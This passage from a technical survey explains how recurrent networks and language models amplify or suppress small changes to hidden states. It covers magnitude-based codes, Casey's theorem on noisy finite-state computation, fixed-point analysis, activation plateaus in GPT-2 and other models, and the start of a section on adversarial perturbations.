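| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

With 64 units, accuracy fell from 87% to 21% when the scale could no longer decay exponentially with position. The gates' behavior also fits the third explanation. In the 64-unit network, the gates closed gradually and together over the sequence, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. In the 1,024-unit network, different groups of gates closed sharply at different times, which gave each position its own part of the state.

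The last column alone does not show which code a network uses, because the size-based change also worked on large networks that had separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the learned scales used in this change, which can differ from unit to unit, can imitate sharply closing gates. The case that the small networks use a size-based code rests on both subspace tests failing and the gates closing gradually.

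A toy model by Csordás and colleagues shows how a network can read such a code. The first symbol's vector enters the state at scale 1, and each later symbol enters at 0.4 times the scale of the one before. Each scale is larger than the sum of all later ones, so the first symbol dominates the output. The model emits that symbol, receives it back as input and subtracts it from the state, which leaves the second symbol as the largest. The ninth symbol enters at a scale of about 0.0007, so two sequences that differ only in that symbol have states less than a thousandth as far apart as two that differ only in the first.

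While the toy model repeats the eight symbols that the sequences share, it subtracts the same vectors from both states, so this gap stays the same absolute size, with a gain of exactly 1 at each step. The gap becomes important because the subtractions remove everything larger. Measuring absolute gain would not reveal that these two nearby states lead to different outputs.

Lack of space only partly explains why the small networks learned this code. Thirty symbols in nine positions give 270 combinations, far more than 64 units can represent with perpendicular directions. But Csordás and colleagues also trained 64-unit networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating. Those networks solved the task too, and the test for pairs of symbols worked on them 95% of the time. Feeding the output back lets a network remove one symbol and reach the next. A linear probe, which has no such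 step, recovered only about 1% of sequences from the 64-unit networks that used the size-based code.

The small networks also learned this code easily in bfloat16. In that format, values near 1 must be at least 0.004 apart, so a single unit could not hold the toy model's ninth symbol on top of the first. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many units may hold redundant copies that compensate for one another's rounding errors.

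*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) still lists the result as a counterexample to the claim that networks represent every feature as a direction. The code suits tasks that need symbols in a fixed order, forwards or backwards, because a network has to remove the symbols stored at larger magnitudes before it can read those stored at smaller ones. Csordás and colleagues think similar codes could arise in language models, which represent many features in a limited number of dimensions, but they did not test this.

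### Chaos that makes memories distinct

A network can also enlarge small differences before it stores a memory. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* (Fang, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) models a finding from chickadees, which hide seeds and remember where they put them. Each time a chickadee hides a seed, its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, produces a sparse pattern of activity unique to that event. These "barcodes" are uncorrelated even between neighbouring sites, although the same neurons' ordinary response to location is similar at those sites.

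The model has 5,000 units with random recurrent weights. Its activity follows

dv/dt = −g(x)v + rJx + p,

where v holds the units' internal values, x is v with negative values set to zero, g limits overall activity, J is the weight matrix and p is the input for the current location. The factor r switches the recurrent connections off during ordinary visits and on when the bird hides or retrieves a seed.

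Weak recurrent weights produce similar activity for neighbouring places, while very strong ones cause chaos that removes all similarity between them. Fang and colleagues chose an intermediate strength, so the activity keeps some information about location but also contains a component, the barcode, that differs sharply between nearby places. A learning rule that strengthens connections between active units then turns the whole pattern into an attractor. When the bird returns, the location input moves the network towards that attractor, which brings back the barcode and the memory of the seed.

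Removing either the barcodes or the similarity between neighbouring places impaired the model's memory. Without barcodes, it merged two nearby caches and falsely detected seeds at the empty places between them. Without the similarity, it detected a cache at the bird's exact location but could not find the nearest one from elsewhere. The full model could find the nearest cache and also tell nearby caches apart. With seeds at the first and third of three neighbouring sites, it usually classified the middle site as empty.

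A reviewer questioned whether chaos could produce reliable barcodes, since it also amplifies noise. Fang and colleagues replied that the network uses chaos only to create a barcode and never has to generate the same one twice, because retrieval depends on the stored attractor. They tested this by adding noise. Recall remained robust when the noise changed at every time step, even at nearly half the strength of the signal. When the noise stayed constant throughout a retrieval, recall became less likely as the noise grew stronger, because on some trials the network failed to settle into any stored attractor. Fang and colleagues do not yet know whether such attractors exist in the birds' brains.

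## The view that a network that works must suppress small differences

Siegelmann and Sontag's stack fails once errors from rounding or noise grow too large. A reliable network has to keep such errors from causing wrong outputs. Mike Casey turned this observation into a theorem about how a reliable network's hidden states are arranged, which is the strongest argument for expecting nearby states to have the same meaning.

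### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, showed that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the minimal machine for that computation, meaning the finite state machine with the fewest states. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a section of an online textbook on discrete-time recurrent networks, spells out the conditions. Each machine state q has its own region X_q of hidden states. The regions do not overlap, and each contains at least a small ball of hidden states. If input symbol k takes the machine from state q to state r, and f_k is the network's update for that symbol, then

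f_k(X_q) ⊆ X_r.

The update moves every hidden state in X_q into X_r. Every hidden state in a region must also produce the output of the corresponding machine state. Some hidden states may belong to no region.

The theorem applies to robust computations, which stay correct under noise. Without noise, a machine state could correspond to a set of isolated points, since a network reaches only countably many hidden states over all finite input strings.

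The proof assumes that noise can move the hidden state by up to ε in any direction after each step, and that the network still gives the right output for every string. Let X_q be the set of hidden states that the noisy network can reach through strings that take the machine to state q. Noise after the last step can move the hidden state anywhere within ε, so X_q contains a ball of radius ε.

Suppose that X_q and X_r share a point, where q and r are different states of the minimal machine. Some string of further inputs must produce different outputs from q and r, because otherwise a smaller machine could use one state for both. But starting from the shared point without further noise, the network can give only one output for that string, which is wrong for at least one of the two states. The regions therefore cannot overlap, and noise-free positions that belong to different machine states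 must be at least 2ε apart.

A bounded space has room for only a limited number of separate balls of radius ε. A single tanh unit with noise of up to 0.01 has room for about 100. The proof also explains why attractors appear. If a symbol keeps the machine in state q, the network maps the region X_q into itself when it reads that symbol. Repeating the symbol therefore keeps the hidden state in X_q and draws it towards an attractor there.

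A network of one unit can show this. Let hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + uₜ), where an input of +5 stores a 1, −5 stores a 0, and 0 leaves the stored bit unchanged. With no input, the state settles near +0.958 or −0.958. The gain at both points is about 0.17, so each step removes about five sixths of any small error. If noise shifts the state by up to 0.26 after every step, a state above 0.44 stays above 0.44 indefinitely, which preserves the stored bit.

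For networks that meet its conditions, the theorem answers Kolen's objection to extracting finite state machines. In these networks, two hidden states in the same region produce the same outputs for every future input, which is Kolen's test for whether they are the same state. The theorem does not cover his three-unit network, because that network performs no finite-state task and a disturbance of 0.01 changes its later outputs.

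Kolen also described two attempts to build the separation into the network. Zeng and colleagues replaced the continuous state with a step function, so the hidden states could only be at the corners of a cube. Kolen doubted the value of the step function because good algorithms for learning finite state machines already existed. Das and Mozer made the network cluster its own states during training.

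Casey's theorem does not require every small difference to shrink. Suppose the one-bit network gains a second unit that runs the chaotic logistic map and does not affect the first unit or the output. The whole network then has a positive Lyapunov exponent, but it stores its bit as reliably as before. Each region is a band of states that share the stored bit, and chaos within the band does not change that bit. A positive exponent therefore does not prove that a network is unreliable.

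### Noise and codes of unlimited precision

*On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1996) proves that any analog noise, however small, reduces the computational power of a broad class of systems to that of finite state machines. The class includes analog neural networks and networks of spiking neurons. The paper also proves an upper bound on the VC dimension of noisy models, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way.

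These results show that noise removes the unlimited memory from Siegelmann and Sontag's construction. Under noise of size ε, a network can keep two k-bit stacks that differ only in the bottom bit distinct only if half the gap between their encodings, 4⁻ᵏ, is larger than ε. This allows at most four bits when ε is 0.001 and nine when it is 0.000001, so making the noise a thousand times smaller adds only about five bits. Errors from earlier steps reduce the usable depth further. A finite state machine can represent each of the 1,023 possible contents of a stack of up to nine bits as a separate state.

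A finite number of states can still be very large. If noise acts separately on each of 64 tanh units and shifts each by up to 0.01, the state has room for about 10¹²⁸ distinguishable regions. The small networks of Csordás and colleagues, which stored symbols at different magnitudes, had to distinguish about 20 trillion sequences of nine symbols. Casey's theorem rules out unlimited depth in a state of fixed size, but it allows a code like theirs to use small differences as long as the gaps between sequences exceed the noise.

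The argument also depends on the state space staying the same size. The Turing-machine transformer that Bates implemented adds a new vector at every step, so its state space grows as the computation gets longer. Such a network can keep every stored item well separated and still exceed the power of a finite state machine.

### Reading a network through its fixed points

If reliable networks rely on attractors, a researcher should be able to find the attractors and read the computation from them. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the standard method, which goes back to work by David Sussillo and Omri Barak in 2013. A fixed point is a state that the network's update F leaves unchanged. To find one, a researcher holds the input x constant and searches for hidden states that minimise

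q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖².

At a fixed point, q is zero. States where q is small but not zero are called slow points, and the network stays near them for a long time.

The Jacobian at each point then shows what happens to small differences there. For a network that updates in steps, differences shrink in directions with eigenvalues smaller than 1 in magnitude, grow in directions with larger ones, and persist in directions with an eigenvalue of 1. A saddle point has both shrinking and growing directions and often lies on the route between two attractors.

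Trained networks often have the structure that Casey's theorem predicts. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a task in which the network must remember whether the last pulse in each of three input channels was up or down. Once every channel has received a pulse, there are eight possible combinations. A normally trained network had eight stable fixed points arranged like the corners of a cube, and saddle points whose unstable directions ran along the cube's edges. The corner near the network's state shows which combination it is remembering.

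In another of their tasks, the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a cue that selects one of them, and must output the running total of the selected stream. Qian and Pehlevan trained forty networks, with ten random starts at each of four initial weight scales. All of them learned the same solution, with two line attractors (lines of approximate fixed points), one for each cue. Differences between states shrink if they are perpendicular to the line but persist if they are along it. Each new number in the selected stream pushes the state along the line, so the state's position on the line represents the total.

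A line attractor suppresses only some small differences. Errors along the line persist, as the total does, and they add up. If each step adds an independent error along the line, typically of size 0.01, the accumulated error after 100 steps is typically about 0.1. A running total also has no fixed number of possible values, so Casey's theorem does not apply to it. The network does not remove differences along the line, but it remains readable because those differences have a consistent meaning.

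*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. This supports using attractors for reading, but it does not show that a network needs fixed points to solve the task.

Qian and Pehlevan found that a network can work without suppressing small differences. After training one network, they trained others with a penalty whenever a linear map could predict the first network's activity from the new network's activity. The penalty ignored the directions that feed the output. The new networks learned all three tasks in the study, using oscillations for memory instead of stable fixed points, so the stored information moved through the state space. On the running-total task, a linear readout recovered the active cue accurately from ordinary networks, but for one of the penalised networks, a readout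 needed nonlinear features to reach similar accuracy.

The ordinary networks usually performed better under training conditions. Under heavy noise, however, one penalised network did moderately better on the running total, and another did so on the three-bit memory. On a task of remembering an angle, a third did significantly better when the noise was heavy and the memory period was long, but significantly worse when the memory period was short. These comparisons involve only two penalised networks per task, but they show that robustness does not require fixed points. This is consistent with Casey's theorem, because an attractor can be a cycle and because the theorem concerns computations that stay correct for any length of time, while these tests used finite trials.

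### Whether training removes chaos

Large random networks are chaotic when their weights are strong enough, so many networks start training in the regime that Kolen warned about. Feeding a network's output back into it can suppress the chaos. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes a method called FORCE, which adjusts the output weights strongly and quickly at the start of training. This makes the feedback strong enough to suppress the chaos while the network learns.

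Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculated when this happens during slow learning of a constant target. As the output approaches the target, the feedback grows and pushes the tanh units towards the flat parts of their curve, where they pass on less of any small difference. Chaos ends when

1 = g² ∫ Dz [φ′(√u z)]²,

where g is the strength of the recurrent weights and u is the variance of the units' activity. The right-hand side has the same form as χ₁, the quantity that Poole and colleagues used to find the boundary of chaos across layers. For g = 1.3, the transition comes when the output, divided by the square root of the number of units, reaches 0.2. Stronger recurrent weights require a larger output. The learning rate changes how long the network takes to reach the transition, but not the output at which it happens.

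Simulations agreed with this theory, but the theory assumes a very large network and a target large enough to make the feedback comparable in size to the internal activity. It also implies that a network whose target is below the critical output could still be chaotic when it finishes learning.

Chaos can also disappear without feedback from the output. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, trained 500 recurrent networks by gradient descent, with initial values of g from 0 to 3. Each network had to remember a point on a circle through a period without input. The networks with large g began in chaos, but training quickly made them stable, and they needed fewer training iterations. Networks typically ended with a ring of fixed points, one for each direction on the circle, whatever their initial g. Chaos at the start is therefore weak evidence of chaos after training, at least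 on simple memory tasks.

The result was less clear for gated networks trained on four related tasks at once. When g was below 6, similar tasks came to produce similar activity, but above 6 the structure was less predictable. Hazelden and colleagues suggest that chaos may be the cause and say that both cases need further study.

Training can also remove chaos from one path and leave it elsewhere. In *Complexity without chaos*, Laje and Buonomano (2012) gave ten random networks of 800 units a brief input pulse, recorded the activity that followed, and trained the recurrent weights to reproduce two seconds of it. A different pulse, not used in training, served as a control. The table shows the average largest Lyapunov exponent per second. They measured the later activity between 8 and 10 seconds, well after the trained window.

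| Activity | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained pulse, trained window | 7.12 | 0.05 |
| Control pulse, same window | 7.29 | 3.05 |
| Trained pulse, later activity | not reported | 2.75 |
| Control pulse, later activity | not reported | 2.27 |

Over two seconds, an exponent of 7.12 per second would enlarge a sufficiently small gap about 1.5 million times, an exponent of 3.05 about 450 times, and an exponent of 0.05 only 1.1 times. The average exponent for the trained path was not significantly different from zero, although one of the ten networks still diverged. In the later activity, eight networks were chaotic and two had settled into repeating cycles. A researcher who measured sensitivity only on the trained path would conclude that these networks were stable and miss the chaos that usually appears with other inputs.

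Some tasks require a network to stay chaotic. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) explains that a network must have a positive Lyapunov exponent to reproduce a chaotic system. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proved that gradients always explode when a network's dynamics are chaotic, which makes training difficult. Forcing all the exponents to zero or below avoids the explosion but fits chaotic data very poorly. The paper's method instead pulls the network back to the correct trajectory during training, at intervals based on the largest exponent.

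### Where the guarantee stops

Casey's theorem covers only noise that the network can withstand. In the one-bit network, noise of up to 0.26 per step never erases a stored 1. If the noise instead pushes the state down by 0.3 at every step, a state that starts at 0.958 crosses zero at the twelfth step. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so it eventually pushes the state across any boundary. If the chance of losing a bit is one in a million per step, the chance of at least one loss in a million steps is about 63%.

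Rounding is often the only internal noise in a language model that runs on a digital computer. In that case, the model's reliability is evidence that it withstands errors of about that size, not the much larger changes researchers make when they edit or replace hidden states. Activation plateaus, regions where changes barely alter a model's output, might provide wider protection, but the theorem does not imply that they exist or that a looped transformer's states converge.

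The requirement that the task be finite-state also excludes many tasks. For example, matching brackets nested to any depth takes unlimited memory, so no noisy network with a bounded state of fixed size can handle every case. A network can still succeed at every depth in a test set, but that is little evidence of how it represents deeper or longer cases, where small differences could matter.

Even a stable network is sensitive near the edge of a basin. The one-bit network normally receives inputs of +5, −5 or 0. If it stores a 0 and receives an input of 1.91, its state moves from −0.958 to about −0.005. An input of 1.92 moves it to about +0.005. With no further input, the first state returns to a stored 0 and the second moves to a stored 1. A network that changes its stored state in response to gradual or ambiguous input will sometimes pass close to such an edge, and its behaviour near its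 attractors is a poor guide to its behaviour there.

A method for reading hidden states can also fail when the network is perfectly reliable. The bottom bit of a ten-bit stack changes the stored number by 64 times the largest rounding error of a 32-bit number just below 1. The network can preserve that difference, but a probe with an error of 0.01 cannot detect it. Casey's regions also need not be compact or even connected. The hidden states for one machine state can lie in many thin pieces between the pieces of another, so a method that groups hidden states by distance can put the two together.

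Running the network forward may enlarge such a difference enough to detect it. According to *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, the entropy rate of a chaotic network measures how quickly a signal hidden in the initial state becomes accessible in this way.

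## What small changes do inside one pass of a trained language model

Casey's theorem describes how a reliable network must treat noise, but not whether a trained transformer damps or enlarges a typical small change. Researchers can test this by changing a hidden state at an early layer and measuring how the output responds. In most directions, a trained model's output barely responds at first as the change grows, then shifts abruptly.

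### How the experiment works

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. They ran it on ten tokens of web text and recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last position. They moved this state in a chosen direction, ran the remaining layers on the changed state, and compared the output with that of the original run. They either moved the state in a straight line or rotated it at constant length, in which case the size of the change is an angle between 0 and 180 degrees.

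To compare the outputs, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two next-token distributions. If pᵢ is the probability of token i in the original run and qᵢ its probability after the change, then

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as the second gives less probability to tokens that were likely under the first. If a model gives two tokens 50% each and a change shifts them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. Heimersheim and Mendel used 0.5 as their threshold for a substantial change.

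Other experiments measure the Euclidean distance between the original and changed runs at a late layer. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues prefer this measure in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) because plots of KL divergence tend to hide what happens while the change is still small.

GPT-2 responds much less to a small change in a direction drawn uniformly from all 768 dimensions than to one in a direction drawn to match the mean and covariance of real states. Uniformly random directions therefore make a model look more robust than it is, and Heimersheim and Mendel used matched directions for their main tests.

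### Plateaus around real states

When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated a real state towards a random point, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. This flat region around a real state is called an activation plateau. When they started instead from a random point with the same mean and covariance as real states, the divergence rose immediately.

States at this layer have a typical length of about 56, so a rotation of 40 degrees moves one by about 38. This is nearly as far as the average distance between two real states in the sample that Giglemiani and colleagues used, which was about 40. They also made 1,000 straight-line changes towards other real states and 1,000 towards random points, and located where the late-layer distance rose most steeply. On average, this happened after a movement of about 21 towards another real state, roughly halfway there, and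 about 26 towards a random point. Rounding errors are many thousands of times smaller than these movements, so plateaus provide far more tolerance than a model needs to run on a digital computer.

Later layers can amplify a change even on a plateau. In the measurements by Giglemiani and colleagues, the late-layer distance grew steadily from the start and then shot up. The plateau is the steady part, where the gain is lower than at the edge but can still be above 1. Plateau experiments compare the response near a real state with the response further away, so they don't by themselves show that small changes shrink.

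Heimersheim and Mendel had expected plateaus because of a theory called superposition, in which a network represents many more features than it has dimensions and gives each feature its own direction. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so every active feature also produces a weak false signal along many others. To compute with these features, the network has to remove the false signals, for instance with a threshold that each feature must exceed before it has any effect. A random change to a 768-dimensional state typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any one direction, so even a large change could stay below every threshold.

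A commenter on their post objected that plateaus do not require superposition, because they would also appear in any model that behaves correctly on normal text, does not react strongly to minor variations in its input, and reads information along particular directions. Heimersheim agreed that other theories could also explain the results, but he still thought the explanation had to involve some form of error correction.

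A second finding in the same post has held up less well. Moving from a real state A towards another real state B changed the output sooner than moving towards a random point, which seemed to show that the model is more sensitive to meaningful directions. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found this comparison flawed because each step along B − A, the direction from A to B, removes part of A as well as adding part of B. They proposed random directions that do not involve the original state, and Heimersheim now thinks that removing part of A may explain much of the difference. This criticism applies to the comparison between directions, not to the existence of plateaus.

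### How layers build a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the effect through GPT-2 Large, a model with 36 layers. They took pairs of texts that differ only in the last token, moved the state at that position gradually from one to the other, and recorded the later states x. With A and B as the later states for the two original texts, they computed

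d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖),

which runs from 0 at A to 1 at B. For some pairs, d rose in nearly a straight line. For others it stayed near 0, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed near 1.

Each additional layer between the change and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. Shinkle and Heimersheim checked this by fixing the number of intervening layers and moving this block of layers through the model. More layers always had the same effect, although early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

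A made-up rule shows how weak effects of this kind add up. Suppose each layer multiplies ln(d/(1 − d)) by 1.1. This leaves the midpoint, 0.5, unchanged and moves all other states slightly towards the nearer end, 0 or 1. After 30 layers, two states that start at 0.40 and 0.42 are about 0.003 apart, a seventh of their original gap, while two that start at 0.49 and 0.51 are about 0.34 apart, 17 times their original gap.

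To find the component responsible, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze parts of the model, holding their outputs constant while the state moved. Freezing the MLPs, the small networks that process each position separately, removed the plateaus completely, while freezing attention had little effect. The MLPs' Jacobians had their largest entries at the plateaus' edges, which confirms that the gain there is high. The curves looked almost the same in a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation, the operation that rescales each vector before a layer reads it. But that version started out as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, so a model trained without normalisation from the start might behave differently.

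### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, including Heimersheim, asked what the plateaus correspond to. They studied Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the state at the last position after the first layer with A + α(B − A), where A and B are the states from two prompts and α takes 50 values from 0 to 1. All earlier positions kept the first prompt's states. For each value of α, they measured how far the output moved as a fraction of its total movement at α = 1.

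One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". The model predicts "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. As the state moved from one prompt's to the other's, the output stayed flat, jumped once, and stayed flat again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output moved in nearly a straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the first pair lies in two different stable regions and the second pair lies in one. The output therefore still changes within a region, but in proportion to the change in the state.

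They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. In models with random weights, the curves were close to straight. The curves became steeper as training progressed and were steeper in larger models. Those of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo stopped steepening earlier in training than those of the 7-billion-parameter one. Poole and colleagues had found that random networks can separate nearby inputs, but training adds these sharp edges. Two-dimensional slices through the 7-billion-parameter model showed smooth gradients before training and distinct patches with increasingly sharp borders as training progressed. In a few slices, existing regions appeared to split during training.

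Stable regions are much larger than polytopes, the smallest regions into which such a network can be divided. Each MLP contains gates that pass or block a signal, and earlier work treated every combination of gate settings as a separate polytope. Between two prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the output typically crossed only one edge of a stable region, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone changed sign. Most of these switches don't change the output abruptly, so describing the network one polytope at a time would involve many distinctions that hardly affect its behaviour.

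Janiak and colleagues also propose that the regions follow distinctions of meaning, but their large-scale check supports only a link to the last token. Pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, and pairs with a slope above 10 had different ones. One of the low-slope pairs was "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which have little in common beyond "the". The experiment changes the state at the last position after only one layer, so that state probably still reflects mostly its own token, and the rest of the context comes from the positions left unchanged. Patching after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, where the state should contain more context, gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump.

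The slopes also show roughly how sharp the edges are. At a slope of 10, moving 2% of the way from one prompt to the other produces 20% of the total change in the output.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. The reason is unclear, especially as a later study did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

### Which directions break a plateau first

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests the superposition account more directly. If a network suppresses false signals but keeps real ones, it should respond more to a change along one feature than to an equally large change spread over two.

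Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the state a after layer 2 by an angle α towards a direction d, keeping its length the same:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u,

where u is the part of d perpendicular to a, scaled to length 1. They measured the resulting distance at the second-to-last layer and took the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this response exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response that the less responsive direction ever reached. They had first tried one threshold for all directions, but sensitivity to different directions varied by a factor of up to about 70 when they measured it by KL divergence, so a common threshold was too high for some and too low for others.

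They then found the plateau-breaking angle for many mixtures of the two directions. Let x and y be the sideways movement along each direction at the moment the plateau breaks, divided by the movement needed along that direction alone. The results closely followed the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

At p = 2 the curve is a circle, and only the total size of the movement matters. If p is greater than 2, the curve bulges outwards, so a mixture of the two directions has to go further than either direction alone to reach the threshold. In the limit of very large p, each direction would have its own independent threshold.

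The experiment compared six types of direction. The 33 contrastive directions, for concepts, natural languages and programming languages, are differences between average states for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". A second type came from sparse autoencoders, tools that express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A third, called MELBO, came from a search for directions that change a later layer as much as possible. The other three types were controls. The table shows the exponents for Gemma-2-9B.

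| Direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random pairs of real states | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for contrastive directions held in five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B). It also held when the experimenters changed the layers, the threshold or the measure of response. As they turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell smoothly from about 2.4 to 2.0.

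The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to move 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far sideways as a pure one, which is about 6% further at p = 2.42 and less than 1% further at p = 2.03. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent may be higher, because their directions only approximate the model's own features. In a toy network whose features they knew exactly, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tested directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features.

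They caution that plateaus might reflect general robustness, such as broad basins of attraction, or a mechanism that returns unusual states to the region where real ones lie. A high exponent also does not show that a direction is a feature. Their preliminary attempts to find features by maximising p produced directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

The model's response to a change in a real hidden state depends partly on the direction of the change. Over the 30 texts, changes along the wealth and gender directions typically produced a larger response than random changes of the same angle. Two states from real texts are likely to differ along meaningful directions, so a plateau measured with random directions overstates how safely one can treat the two states as equivalent.

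### States assembled from learned features

If plateaus surround real states because those states consist of proper features, then a new combination of such features should also have a plateau around it. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small using the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. They replaced each active direction in a real state with another that is active about equally often, at the same strength. In a more careful version, they also chose the new directions so that the angles between the strongest one and all the others matched those in the real state.

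The careful versions behaved almost like real states when used as targets. When a real state moved towards a careful version, the steepest rise came after 43.5 steps on average, compared with 41.1 for a real target, 49.6 for the simpler version and 52.5 for a random point.

Giglemiani and colleagues started from each kind of state, moved it towards random points, and recorded when the late-layer distance passed a fixed value. Real states had clearly flatter plateaus than either kind of assembled state, and the simpler assembled states had the least flat surroundings. A separate check indicated that autoencoder errors contributed very little to this difference.

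So the region around a real state depends on more than which features the state contains and their angles to the strongest one. A researcher who adds or swaps features may therefore produce a vector that looks ordinary when checked with an outside tool but sits on a much smaller plateau, where a small further error has a larger effect.

### Growth in a few directions

Plateaus are compatible with Farid's finding that training made each layer of Pythia stretch small changes more. Farid measured the direction that grows most, and a typical change can shrink even when that direction grows. In the two small models that Farid followed, the exponent for the whole pass settled within the first 3% of training, while the exponents for the separate layers kept growing.

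For example, if a pass enlarges one of 4,096 directions tenfold and shrinks the others to a tenth, a random change typically ends up at about 0.19 of its original length. Most of what remains points along the direction that grew.

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) found a milder form of this pattern in three large language models. They computed the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the full Jacobians instead of a single summary number. Early layers mainly rotated small changes, while late layers mostly stretched or shrank them along fixed perpendicular directions. Over the whole pass, the layers concentrated changes into a small fraction of the dimensions that the residual stream effectively uses. Training produced both this concentration and the difference between early and late layers.

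Larger displacements can also fade. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved residual streams to arbitrary points in a space made up of the main directions of variation, then let the remaining layers run. States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned towards their usual path more reliably than those displaced elsewhere. The test covered only a few directions, and a state can return near an average path without recovering the particular information it held.

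By contrast, *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signatures of deterministic chaos in language models, but its main evidence is that trajectories diverge over the many passes a model makes as it generates text. The measurements within a single pass are consistent with each other if trained layers suppress most random changes, pass on changes along a limited number of directions, and sharply enlarge differences at the boundaries between regions.

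### How often real states lie near an edge

An outside reader can reasonably treat nearby states alike if they lie in the same stable region, but not if an edge separates them. This matters more in practice when more natural states lie close to an edge.

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) ran six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and measured the margin between the two highest token scores at every position. The margin was below 0.5 at 40% to 51% of positions, depending on the model. At a margin of 0.5, the top token is about 1.65 times as likely as the runner-up. At the closest 5% of positions, the margin was below about 0.05, so the two tokens were almost equally likely. Larger models had higher margins on average, but the margins at their closest 5% of positions were about as small as in the smaller models. For small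 margins, the share of positions below a given value was roughly proportional to that value, which suggests that about 0.5% of positions have a margin below 0.005.

These figures need confirmation. The reported margins are only about 1.5 to 1.8 even at the 95th percentile, so the top token would be at most four to six times as likely as the next in nearly all positions. That is surprisingly low for models that can complete many common words and phrases with near certainty.

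Mabrok's margins also measure how close the final state is to a different kind of edge, where the highest-scoring token changes. Crossing this edge changes the text if the model always picks the top token, but the probabilities hardly change, so a model that samples its tokens would behave almost as before. At the edge of a plateau, by contrast, a small change to an early state shifts the whole distribution. A state can be close to either kind of edge without being close to the other.

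None of these experiments measures how far natural states are from the nearest plateau edge, but the results of Giglemiani and colleagues offer an indirect clue. On the way from one real state to another, the steepest rise came after 41 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. Along such paths, it should rarely come within the first ten steps, which is about three standard deviations earlier than average. But each path tests only one direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the nearest edge may lie in another direction.

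## Small changes chosen to do the most damage

A real hidden state can be far from the edge of its activation plateau in random directions but close to it in some other direction. Anyone who can compute the network's derivatives can look for that direction and make a small change along it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly in this way to cause an error.

### Random and aligned changes

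Consider a linear readout that computes a score w·h from a state h of d numbers. A change δ moves the score by

w·δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and δ. For a change of fixed length, the effect is largest when δ points along w, which makes cos θ equal to 1. For any direction, the squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction favours none of the axes, so its squared cosine with w is 1/d on average. A random change therefore typically moves the score by about 1/√d of what the best-aligned change does, which is 1/64 when d is 4,096.

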